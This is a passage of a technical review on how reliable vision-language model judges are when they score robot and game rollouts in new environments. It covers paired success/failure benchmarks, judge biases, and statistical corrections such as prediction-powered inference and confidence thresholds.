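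*Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) tests a different form of pooling. Several VLMs used a 1-to-5 scale to rate answers to questions about videos. GPT-4o then gave a final rating based on their reviews and the video. The researchers compared this rating with one from a debate between language models that had a reference answer but couldn't see the video. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences in rating more than small ones.

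On its own, GPT-4o agreed moderately well with the debate (kappa of 0.60 on questions about social context and 0.55 on visual context). Two weaker judges, Video-LLaVA and LLaMA-VID, had kappas near zero. They gave nearly every model they assessed a rating close to 4, while the debate gave LLaMA-VID's own answers less than 2 on average. When GPT-4o read the weaker judges' reviews first, its kappa ranged from 0.03 to 0.43 across the types of question. Using only the most reliable judges for each type helped in some cases, but overall agreement was still lower than with GPT-4o alone.

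This result doesn't count against every kind of pooling. GPT-4o read the other reviews before deciding, so it could have adopted their mistakes, which wouldn't happen in a vote among separate judges. The debate is also an imperfect standard because its ratings didn't come from people. GPT-4o took part in the debate without the video, which may have raised the debate's agreement with GPT-4o as a judge.

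Liu and Zhang also fine-tuned Video-LLaVA to understand video better, but this improved its kappa only slightly and didn't remove its bias towards generous ratings.

The weaker judges again gave inflated ratings when the main comparison was repeated on a second collection of videos. This is some evidence that the bias carries over to new material, but the study didn't include a judge tuned on one environment and moved to another.

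Pooling judges helps least against a bias they all share. If three VLMs all infer skiing from a snowy mountain, they will agree on the same wrong answer. Most VLMs that Alzahrani and colleagues tested made the same kind of error on altered images, so adding more of them to a panel would often add votes for the usual count. Choosing judges by their past reliability has a similar weakness in a new environment, because judges that were accurate on Skygarden may all have learned to rely on its ledges.

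## Does the verdict follow the event or the way it is shown?

A judge that answers "jumping" whenever it sees a ledge will give the same answer for two clips recorded at the same ledge, even if the character jumps in only one. Pairs of clips with the same scenery but different outcomes can therefore expose a shortcut that does not show up in ordinary accuracy. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* builds a test from such pairs. It also checks for the opposite fault, a verdict that changes when only the look or order of the frames has changed.

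### State-Conditional Invariance

The paper calls its requirement State-Conditional Invariance. Let s be what happened in a rollout (the states, the actions and the task), φ the way the frames and prompt present it, and ŷ the judge's verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The formal condition is

$$\hat{y} \perp \phi \mid s.$$

For a given event, the verdict should not depend on how the event is shown. If a judge labels a successful clip a "success", it should give the same label to that clip in slightly different colours.

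A judge that always answers "fail" meets this condition, because its verdict never changes. The paper therefore also requires the judge to give ŷ = 1 for a successful rollout and ŷ = 0 for a matched failure, which differs from the success by one change to the world.

### One puzzle in three versions

The paper's benchmark, GridWM-Judge, uses MiniGrid, a set of small two-dimensional puzzles in which an agent moves between squares. The simulator records every state, so nobody has to decide by eye whether an attempt succeeded.

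In the puzzle DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. A planning program finds a sequence of actions that works. The benchmark turns the run into a storyboard of key frames, for which the right verdict is "success".

A re-rendered version shows the same run with mild image noise, altered colours or the frames in reverse order, but the right verdict is still "success".

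To make the matched failure, the simulator moves or removes the goal square before the first step and then replays the same actions. The agent still picks up the key and unlocks the door, but it never reaches the goal. The right verdict is now "fail", but a judge that approves any run with a key and an open door will still approve it.

A judge could use a different shortcut on some of these failures. In the puzzles KeyCorridor and MultiRoom, the change removes the target, so a judge could reject the run just because no target is visible, without following what the agent did.

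### Three measures, and a judge that always says "fail"

Acceptance is the share of successful runs that the judge calls successes, and rejection is the share of matched failures that it calls failures. They are sensitivity and specificity, measured on matched pairs. The main measure is the share of pairs in which the judge gets both verdicts right:

$$\text{both right} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} A_g C_g.$$

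Here G is the number of pairs. A_g is 1 if the judge accepts the success in pair g and 0 otherwise, and C_g is 1 if the judge rejects the failure in that pair and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a judge says "fail" to every clip in 100 pairs. Its verdicts never change when someone re-renders a clip, so its consistency is 100%. Its rejection is also 100%, but its acceptance is zero, and it never gets both verdicts in a pair right.

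This happens with real models. An earlier paper on the benchmark, *GridWM-Judge*, tested 13 VLMs and found that weaker ones relied on nearly constant verdicts, while stronger ones tracked the state more closely but were more sensitive to harmless changes. The default verdict can also be "success". *Let's Think in Two Steps* found that VLMs strongly tended to approve too much when checking agents' work in web navigation, computer use and robotics.

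Acceptance and rejection don't determine the paired score. A judge that gets 80 of 100 successes and 80 of 100 failures right could have both verdicts right in anything from 60 to 80 pairs, depending on whether its mistakes fall in the same pairs. The measures do obey one simple rule:

$$\text{both right} - \text{both wrong} = \text{acceptance} + \text{rejection} - 1.$$

A judge that can't tell successes from failures gets both clips in a pair right as often as it gets both wrong, so this difference is zero on average. Flipping a coin for each clip would get both right in 25% of pairs and both wrong in another 25%. A judge that usually gives similar-looking clips the same verdict can get both right in well under 25% of pairs and still be slightly better than chance, as long as it gets both wrong even less often.

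Other benchmarks use the same kind of scoring. One measure in *NaturalBench* gives a point only if a model answers a question correctly for two different images. *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* pairs similar videos that have the same question but opposite answers. People scored 92.9% on this benchmark, and the best open model scored 40.2%.

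### Results on 432 pairs

In the main paired test, the judge first sees a successful example and then the run it must assess. The prompt doesn't state the goal, so the judge must infer it from the example. The expanded version has 432 pairs from nine puzzle configurations. The table gives the results in percent, with two 95% intervals for the paired score, one from resampling pairs and one from resampling whole configurations.

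| Judge | Acceptance | Rejection | Both right | Interval, pairs | Interval, configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2 | 63.7 | 61.3 | 56.7–66.0 | 33.5–76.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.0 | 53.0 | 32.2 | 27.8–36.6 | 22.6–46.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.3 | 93.3 | 8.8 | 6.2–11.6 | 3.7–18.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0–0.0 | 0.0–0.0 |

Qwen3-32B called every run a success, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to have rejected both runs in about 84% of pairs.

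GPT-5.4 had no such fixed habit, but it still gave both runs the same verdict in about 61% of pairs. By the rule above, it got both wrong in about 7%. So when its two verdicts differed, they were the right way round about four times in five. It evidently noticed some of the changes that mattered and overlooked most of them. (These breakdowns treat unreadable answers as wrong verdicts, as the paper's scoring does.)

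Counting only the successes each model accepted would reverse the order of these two models. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted a success, it rejected the matching failure 77.6% of the time, compared with 44.7% for GPT-5.4. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted so few successes that its figure covers only a small part of the test. The paper flags any judge that accepts fewer than 10% of successes, and advises against drawing conclusions from this conditional figure when a judge has accepted fewer than ten successes.

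The scores also depend heavily on the prompt. In a smaller experiment with identical runs and images, a direct question gave paired scores of 36.7% for GPT-5.4 and 22.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a structured verdict format, GPT-5.4 fell to 26.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose to 54.1% because it accepted 69% of successes instead of 26%. The 8.8% therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and much of it reflects how rarely the model answers "success".

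### Seeing the run and judging it

A judge can get a pair wrong because it misreads the picture or reasons badly about what it has seen. To separate these causes, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same 98 groups of runs either as images or as selected facts from the simulator's records. The facts did not include the exact goal, the reward or anything that gave away the outcome.

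GPT-5.4's paired score rose from 46.9% (interval 36.7 to 57.1) with images to 76.5% (68.4 to 84.7) with facts instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 60.2% to 92.9%, and to 99.0% with facts and images together. If GPT-5.4 had used the images as effectively as the facts, it would have judged more than half of the pairs it failed with images correctly. It still failed nearly a quarter of the pairs when given only the facts.

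A separate test also suggests a problem with perception. When GPT-5.4 was asked to describe a single frame, it correctly identified what was directly in front of the agent only 44% of the time.

Better perception explains only part of the gain. The facts also made it much easier to identify the goal, which the judge had to infer from the example run. GPT-5.4 named the objective correctly in 40.5% of cases with images and 90.5% with facts. With images, 73.1% of its individual verdicts were right, but it got the task type, the objective and the verdict all right in only 32.0% of cases. In about four cases in ten, it reached the right verdict but misidentified the task type, the objective or both.

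The size of the gain beyond these puzzles is also uncertain. The confidence interval for GPT-5.4's improvement excludes zero when the researchers resample pairs but includes zero when they resample whole environments.

### Three-dimensional scenes

The researchers repeated parts of the test in two 3D simulators. In MiniWorld, which shows simple rooms from the agent's viewpoint, ten models averaged 54% accuracy at telling successes from failures. Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 78%. The paper doesn't give paired scores for this simulator, so these figures alone can't rule out that a model always gives the same verdict.

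The 100 Habitat pairs come from 18 scenes in a simulator of furnished homes. The failures use the same actions but change what an action does to a movable object. The table gives results in percent, with and without a successful example.

| Judge | Example shown | Acceptance | Rejection | Both right | Interval, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | No | 28 | 90 | 23 | 15–32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 58 | 52 | 16 | 9–24 |
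| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 87 | 57 | 47 | 37–57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 97 | 21 | 20 | 12–28 |

The example made both judges approve more often but did not make them better at telling the runs apart. Gemini 3 Flash got both verdicts right in 20% of the pairs here, compared with 61% of the grid-world pairs in the same kind of test. The interventions and images both differ from MiniGrid's, so the drop can't be attributed to 3D rendering alone.

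### Changes of layout, order and wording

The test's results on presentation were less clear. Ten models judged 18 groups of runs in two layouts, with the frames either combined in one image or supplied separately. The average paired score was 16.3% with the combined image and 33.7% with separate images. Five models did better with separate images and five scored the same, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.063).

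This doesn't show that layout is harmless. The researchers used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ignores ties and so left only five models. With five models, the smallest p-value a two-sided test can give is 0.063, so no result could have passed the usual 0.05 threshold. The layouts also differed in prompt wording and, in some cases, run date, so even a significant result wouldn't have isolated the effect of layout.

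Average accuracy can hide changes in individual verdicts. Reversing the order of the frames lowered accuracy by only 4.1 points over 1,080 comparisons, but it turned 136 right verdicts wrong and 92 wrong verdicts right, 21% of the total. Image noise changed 12% of verdicts, although average accuracy rose slightly. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between calls to the same model. None of the 180 more detailed comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

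For robots, the evidence about task wording is better and includes tuned judges. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, kept 2,390 robot recordings fixed and reworded their instructions, for example changing "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" to "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". Three other models checked that each rewrite kept the meaning. The researchers then counted the recordings that got a failing score (1 or 2) with one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) with another.

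When the rewrites turned a description of the action into a description of the goal, or the reverse, GPT-5.1 gave contradictory verdicts on 30.0% of recordings. The untuned Qwen3-VL 8B did so on 25.7%, compared with 11.4% for RoboReward 8B and 8.6% for RoboReward 4B. The two tuned judges also had the smallest errors of all the models tested, so they weren't stable merely because they repeated one score. But the recordings come from RoboReward's own test set, which draws on the same labs as its training data. The result therefore shows that tuning can make a judge steadier in familiar labs, but not whether it does so in new ones.

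### Running the test on a tuned judge in a new environment

The GridWM-Judge scores are weak evidence about a judge like UNIVERSE. MiniGrid is far simpler than real or generated video, and a planner produced every run, so there are no clumsy or half-finished attempts. Except for two LLaVA-Critic models used in exploratory runs, the judges were not specially trained as evaluators. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also have successors. Chen tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on hobbyists' robot videos with clear outcomes, and each labelled more than 92% of them correctly.

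The method transfers more easily than the scores. To test UNIVERSE on map G, researchers could start with real gameplay, where the outcome is available from the game engine. They would record a character jumping onto a ledge, then move the starting point back a few steps and replay the same controller inputs, so that the jump falls short. The answer to "Does the character land on higher ground?" would be "yes" for the first clip and "no" for the second. They would need to put the question to UNIVERSE in a form it was trained on, such as whether the character is jumping up.

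The ledge has to stay visible in both clips. If the researchers removed it to make the jump fail, a judge that only checked for a ledge would get both answers right.

They would then re-render each clip with different brightness, compression or camera position, and check that the answers stay the same. *MAWILE* (2026), a workbench for testing LLM judges, requires every such change to come with its expected effect on the verdict and a way to validate it. In video, heavy compression might hide the character's feet, so a person should confirm that the evidence is still visible before anyone counts a changed verdict as a fault.

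For generated clips, the researchers could give a world model the same opening frames with two different commands, but the clips might not differ as intended. Cai, Song and colleagues (2026) gave nine video generators pairs of prompts that differed in one physical detail, such as braking gently or hard, in *What-If World*. No generator scored above 52% on the paired measure, and the open ones scored about 28%. People would therefore have to label each clip without seeing the command or the judge's answer, and the researchers would keep only pairs with different outcomes.

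Robots can supply matched pairs without a simulator. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran the same policies repeatedly from the same starting conditions until they had both successes and failures. They used frames from these runs to tune Qwen2.5-VL 7B to choose which of two frames shows more progress. In simulated kitchens, the tuned model chose correctly 93.6% of the time, and 91.4% with objects absent from its training. An untuned Gemini 3 scored 54.7%. A version of the Qwen model tuned only on successes did 26% worse at telling successes from failures.

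That is encouraging for tuned judges, but it's an easier test. The model saw both frames together and had to choose one, so it couldn't approve or reject both. Many of the test pairs were also an earlier and a later frame from the same successful run. A judge that gives separate verdicts, like RoboJev, should see each recording alone.

Failure examples that are easier to produce need more care. Chen made some training examples by cutting successful recordings short, and warns that a shortened recording may still satisfy a simple instruction. For RoboReward, Lee and colleagues swapped the instruction, which tests whether the judge's verdict depends on the instruction, but not whether the judge can detect a small difference in what happened.

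The tuned judge and its base model should assess the same pairs from the familiar and the new environment. Judging by the Habitat intervals, around 100 pairs per environment would give a margin of error of roughly ten points. Suppose the tuned judge gets both verdicts right in 80% of pairs on Skygarden and 50% on map G. If it correctly accepts clips more often on map G but correctly rejects them far less often, it has become biased towards answering "yes". If it does worse at both and people can still read the clips easily, it is failing to recognise the event in its new surroundings.

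## How can a judge's results be corrected in a new environment?

A judge that makes more mistakes on a new map can still give an accurate success rate, provided that someone measures the mistakes and allows for them. Let p be the true share of rollouts that succeed, s the judge's sensitivity and c its specificity. The judge approves a share s of the successes and, wrongly, a share 1 − c of the failures, so the measured success rate is

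$$m = sp + (1-c)(1-p).$$

Suppose a robot policy succeeds in 30% of its rollouts in both a familiar and a new environment. In the familiar one, the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95, so it labels 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 32% of rollouts successful. In the new one, its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.70, so it labels 0.80 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 45% successful. The apparent improvement of 13 percentage points comes entirely from the change in the judge's accuracy.

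The two kinds of mistake cancel when p = (1 − c)/(2 − s − c), which is 60% in the new environment. The judge overstates success rates below 60% and understates those above it. It reports a 30% success rate for a policy that never succeeds and 80% for one that always succeeds.

### Inverting the formula

Solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{m + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

With the new environment's error rates, the corrected result is (0.45 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.15/0.50, or 30%. With the familiar environment's error rates, it is (0.45 + 0.95 − 1)/0.90, or 44%. The familiar environment's error rates remove almost none of the bias, so the correction requires human labels from the new environment.

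Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to text judges and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in s and c. In a test on human votes between chatbot answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six chatbots, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. The labelled examples were a random tenth of the same data, so this was not a test of a new environment.

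The denominator, s + c − 1, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that performs no better than chance. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the measured rate, m, so when J is 0.5, a two-point error in m becomes a four-point error in p.

### When a biased judge still ranks policies correctly

Many users only want to know which policy is better. If s and c are the same for every policy, then m = (1 − c) + Jp, which rises with p as long as J is positive. The judge then ranks the policies correctly, apart from chance, even if every measured success rate is wrong. But the measured gaps between policies shrink. With a J of 0.5, a true difference of ten points looks like five, and detecting it takes roughly four times as many rollouts.

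A judge can rank two policies in the wrong order when its error rates differ between them. Suppose policy A succeeds 40% of the time, and its failures are obvious because it never touches the cup. Policy B succeeds 30% of the time and usually fails by leaving the cup at the edge of the plate. The judge's sensitivity is 0.80 for both policies, but its specificity is 0.90 for A and 0.70 for B. The judge would then report a success rate of 38% for A and 45% for B.

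In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found such a reversal with two text judges that graded answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J of 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53).

Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates made the comparison worse. The corrected scores put Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind, and neither 95% interval included zero. Using separate error rates for each model avoided this false confidence, but the intervals were about 100 points wide.

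A shared correction can mislead even when a check finds no clear difference in J between models. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no clear difference in J, and the two models' true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind, again with intervals that excluded zero. Close comparisons need separate labels for each model. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) uses an LLM judge to compare two models and similarly assumes that the judge is equally accurate on the outputs of both.

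### RoboWorld's correlation of 0.989

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye et al., 2026) ran eight robot policies inside a world model and had GPT-4o score 4,186 rollouts from 0 to 5 for task progress. It compared each policy's score with its place on the RoboArena leaderboard, which is based on people's scores of real-world robot attempts. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, was 0.989. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings, was 0.970.

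This is strong evidence that the system ranks these policies well. It is much weaker evidence that the judge is accurate, because a judge with the same error rates for every policy would still give a Pearson correlation of 1, however large its bias. The correlation can also be high when the system ranks the wrong policy first. For example, if four policies truly succeed 10%, 30%, 50% and 52% of the time and the system reports 35%, 45%, 57% and 54%, the correlation is 0.99, but the system ranks the best policy second.

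The scoring method can produce errors that hardly affect the ranking. GPT-4o scores each half of a 30-second rollout separately, and the rollout gets the higher score. If GPT-4o wrongly gave full marks to 10% of failed halves, and these errors were independent, 19% of rollouts in which both halves failed would get full marks. A policy that reaches the goal and then undoes its work can also keep full marks.

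When the judge's scores were reduced to success or failure, the Pearson correlation fell to 0.901. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, it was 0.876. Jeon and colleagues argue that binary verdicts count the world model's mistakes against the policy, for example when an object vanishes from the robot's grip. Their 0-to-5 scale gives partial credit in such cases. That makes sense for ranking, but the score no longer estimates a success rate. The scale's advantage is also uncertain, because with only eight policies the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.901 runs from about 0.54 to 0.98.

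They also edited the opening images to show places such as a mine tunnel and a spacecraft, and the scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the same leaderboard, which comes from ordinary scenes. The new scenery therefore barely changed the ranking, but nobody ran the policies in a real mine to check whether the ranking was right there.

People can also judge the rollouts. Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation* reports a correlation of 0.95 across eight policies, with about ten people grading each of 1,450 simulated rollouts. The result shows that even careful human grading leaves the world model's errors in place. The study used a different world model, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o judges better than people.

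### A reversed ranking in WorldGym's early results

In an early version of WorldGym, Quevedo and colleagues tested it against LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator where they knew the true success rates. They added three levels of random noise to a policy's actions, which lowered its true success rate to 9%, 6% and 0%. The world model and judge together gave estimates of 50%, 28% and 12%, which were far too high but in the right order.

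For the original policy, which had supplied some of the world model's training data, the estimates were too low, but their order was again right. They were 69%, 56%, 28% and 16% on four groups of tasks, where the true rates were 91%, 72%, 56% and 47%.

However, combining the two sets of results reverses the ranking of two policies. Averaged over the four groups, the original policy succeeded about two thirds of the time, but the system reported 42%. It reported 50% for the policy with the least noise, which actually succeeded 9% of the time. That 50% has a standard error of 15 points, so the reversal could be chance, but the system clearly failed to show the large gap between the two policies.

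The judge probably wasn't the main reason a 9% success rate was estimated as 50%. It would have had to approve about 46% of failures, but on recordings from LIBERO, GPT-4o approved very few failures and recognised about 95% of successes. Quevedo and colleagues suggest that when a policy's actions are unlike those in the world model's training data, the world model generates successes that would not have happened. The judge may also be worse on generated clips than on recordings. Human labels for the generated clips would show how much the judge and the world model each contributed to the error.

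*Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found a milder form of the same pattern. Two world models both made tasks too easy for three policies, but the one with extra training ranked the policies closer to their real order. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that such agreement depends on the policies tested. A new controller may reach unfamiliar states or exploit a flaw in the world model.

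The published version of WorldGym reports that its success rates correlate highly with those of real robots and that it preserves rankings across policy versions, sizes and training checkpoints. A summary of the paper gives the correlation as 0.78. The meaning of this figure depends on what each data point represents. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, which reran WorldGym's tests, calculated correlations over the 17 tasks for each policy and over the 51 combinations of policy and task. A system could score well on either measure by predicting which tasks are hard, even if it couldn't distinguish between the policies.

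### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines many judge verdicts with a few human labels. The judge assesses N clips, and people label a random sample of n clips from the same source. Let ẑ be the judge's verdict and z the human label, each 1 for success and 0 for failure. The estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{z}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(z_j - \hat{z}_j).$$

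The first term is the judge's measured rate, and the second is its average error on the labelled clips. Suppose the judge approves 45% of 5,000 clips. In a random sample of 200, people find that 32% succeeded, while the judge approves 47%. The estimate is 45 + (32 − 47) = 30%. This is lower than 32% because the judge approved a slightly larger share of the sample than of the full set.

A poor judge can add more noise than information. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the judge a weight, λ:

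$$\hat{p} = \bar{z} + \lambda\,(m_N - m_n).$$

Here z̄ is the success rate according to people, and m_N and m_n are the judge's measured rates on the full set and on the labelled sample. λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and λ = 0 ignores the judge. The best λ is approximately p(1 − p)J/[m(1 − m)], which is 0.42 in this example, and using it changes the estimate to 31%.

The table below shows roughly how many human labels each method needs to estimate the success rate with a 95% margin of error of five percentage points. The numbers apply when the true rate is 30%, the judge has assessed a very large number of clips, and people label a random sample of clips from the new environment.

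| Method | Judge with s = c = 0.95 | Judge with s = 0.80, c = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 320 | 320 |
| Inverted formula | 90 | 1,200 |
| Ordinary PPI | 75 | 380 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 70 | 255 |

Every correction saves most of the labelling when the judge is good. With the weak judge, the inverted formula needs almost four times as many labels as estimating the success rate from labels alone, because it uses the labels only to estimate s and c, not to measure the success rate directly. PPI++ still helps with the weak judge, but it saves only a fifth of the labels.

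Lee and colleagues work out when the inverted formula beats using human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and half of the rollouts succeed, both must be at least 0.85. None of the seven judges they tested on the chatbot votes was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. RoboJev, which has a balanced accuracy of 78% in unseen labs, would also fall short at that success rate if its sensitivity and specificity were about equal. The 2026 paper *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* finds that PPI++ has its largest advantage over the inverted formula when J is small, but it leaves distribution shift to future work.

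Human labels for generated clips correct only the judge's errors. They give the success rate inside the world model, which may differ from the real success rate, as WorldGym's results show. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies PPI to the whole system. Its method, SureSim, runs a policy in many simulated environments and tests it in real trials of a random subset of them. The real outcomes replace the human labels, so the correction also covers the simulator's errors. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, also recommends checking such systems against paired real outcomes.

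### Recalibrating the judge's scores

If a judge gives probabilities, developers can recalibrate them with labels from the new environment. A common method replaces each probability q with

$$q' = \sigma\bigl(a \log\tfrac{q}{1-q} + b\bigr),$$

where σ converts the result back to a probability, and the labels determine a and b. RoboJev tended to underestimate the chance of success in unseen labs, which a positive b could help to correct. With a = 1 and b = 0.8, a probability of 40% becomes 60%, so a clip that the judge would have rejected at a cut-off of 0.5 now passes.

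Recalibration leaves the order of the scores unchanged as long as *a* is positive. It can therefore fix a badly placed cut-off, but not a judge that scores failures higher than successes.

A recalibrated judge can become miscalibrated again when it scores a better policy. Suppose developers calibrate it on clips with a 30% success rate, and a certain score then means a 50% chance of success. If a new policy succeeds 60% of the time, and its successes and failures each look the same as before, that score now means a 78% chance.

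Another option is to get better probabilities from the judge itself. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, asked GPT-4 Turbo which of two answers people would prefer. It was right 72% of the time, but its probabilities had a calibration error of 0.217. They then prompted it five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averaged the results. The error fell to 0.095, or to 0.113 when the preferences in the examples were random, so most of the improvement came from varying the prompt, not from imitating particular people.

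### Sending uncertain cases to people

A judge can label the clips it is confident about and leave the rest to people. Jung and colleagues set the confidence threshold with a statistical test. They start with a very high threshold and use human labels to calculate an upper bound on the judge's error rate above it. They then lower the threshold step by step and stop before the bound exceeds the target error rate. For example, to be 90% confident that the judge's true error rate is no more than 10%, a user with 100 human-labelled clips above the threshold can accept at most five disagreements between the judge and people.

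The test on chatbot votes used 500 labels and aimed for 85% agreement with people. GPT-4 alone reached about 78%. A cascade that started with a small model and passed uncertain cases to larger ones gave a verdict on 63% of the cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials. With GPT-4, choosing the lowest confidence threshold that seemed good enough on the labelled data, without a safety margin, met the target in only 54% of trials.

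This guarantee limits the total share of wrong verdicts, not each kind of mistake, so a judge that approves everything can meet it when nearly all the clips above the threshold are successes. Users who care about failures need separate thresholds for approvals and rejections, or at least separate checks. Dropping the uncertain clips could also inflate the success rate, since those clips may fail more often than the rest.

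Showing that no threshold works is harder than checking one. Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, consider a vendor who claims that some setting of a system will accept at least a share κ of cases with an error rate of at most α. An auditor who shows that one setting fails hasn't refuted the claim, because the vendor can pick another. If a setting may accept up to K separate ranges of scores, and every setting misses the error target by at least γ, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to

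$$\frac{K(1-\kappa)}{\kappa\gamma^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The result holds for large K and small γ, so it is a guide to what makes an audit expensive, not a way to calculate its exact size. Allowing twice as many ranges roughly doubles the cost, and halving γ quadruples it. A claim to accept 90% of cases is cheaper to refute than a claim to accept 50%, by a factor of 4.4 in the paper's simulations with four ranges. A judge with one simple threshold is therefore easier to audit than one with a complicated rule. The audit also needs fresh labels from the environment where the judge will work.

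### Which guarantees fail in a new environment

Each method assumes that something stays the same between the labelled clips and the clips being assessed.

| Method | What must stay the same | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted formula | Sensitivity and specificity | Failures look more like successes on the new map |
| PPI and PPI++ | The source of the clips, including their success rate | A better policy replaces the old one |
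| Recalibration | The chance of success at each score | The success rate changes |
| Confidence threshold | The error rate above the threshold | The judge is confident but wrong in unfamiliar scenery |

Of these methods, only the inverted formula stays correct under label shift, where the success rate changes but the judge's sensitivity and specificity do not. Suppose people label clips from a policy that succeeds 30% of the time, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.70 reports 45% success on those clips. For a new policy that succeeds 60% of the time, the judge reports 60%. The inverted formula also gives 60%, but ordinary PPI with the old labels gives 60 + (30 − 45) = 45%, and PPI++ gives 36%.

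None of the methods in the table works if the judge's accuracy changes. In the example at the start of this section, ordinary PPI with labels from the familiar environment gives 43% instead of 30%, hardly better than the inverted formula's 44%.

Jung and colleagues tested their threshold under one kind of shift, by setting it on answers from some chatbots and using it on answers from others. It still met its target more than 90% of the time. But the questions came from the same source, so the test is closer to judging a new generator on a familiar map than to judging rollouts on a new map. The mathematical guarantee doesn't cover either case.

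If a new environment changes the mix of clips but not the judge's average error on each kind of clip, researchers can reuse old labels by giving more weight to clips that resemble the new ones. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studies corrections for such shifts in both the content and the people who rate it. In its data, the change in content mattered more. Weighting can't help if the two environments have almost no comparable clips.

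### A procedure for a new environment

The following steps use PPI++ because it needs the fewest labels and depends least on the judge's quality. The numbers are based on an assumed success rate near 30% and an assumed judge accuracy of 95% in the familiar environment.

1. Write down what counts as success, and decide whether the aim is to measure success in the generated clips or on a real robot. For a real robot, use real trials in place of human labels.
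2. Choose 50 clips at random from the new environment, without removing the confusing ones. Have two people label each clip without seeing the judge's verdict, and a third settle any disagreements.
3. Count the judge's errors. A judge that is still 95% accurate will make six or more only about 4% of the time. One with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.70 will almost always make at least six.
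4. If there are five errors or fewer, label another 50 clips. Otherwise, label another 200. Then estimate the success rate with PPI++. The margin will be about four points if the judge is as good as before, and about five if it has become as weak as in the example.
5. Repeat the labelling for each policy or world model in the comparison. With the weak judge, the margin for a difference between two policies is about seven points. Report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each, with intervals, as Fiedler recommends.
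6. To let the judge settle confident cases alone, set the threshold with labels from the new environment. If 60% of clips clear it, about 170 labels will provide the 100 accepted clips in the earlier example.
7. Label a new random sample of 50 whenever the policy, the world model, the prompt or the environment changes.

Comparing two policies in one new environment would take about 200 labelled clips if the judge stayed accurate, and about 500 if it became as weak as in the example. Allowing a margin of ten points instead of five would cut these numbers to about a quarter, but the formulas are less reliable with so few clips, so 100 per policy is a sensible minimum.
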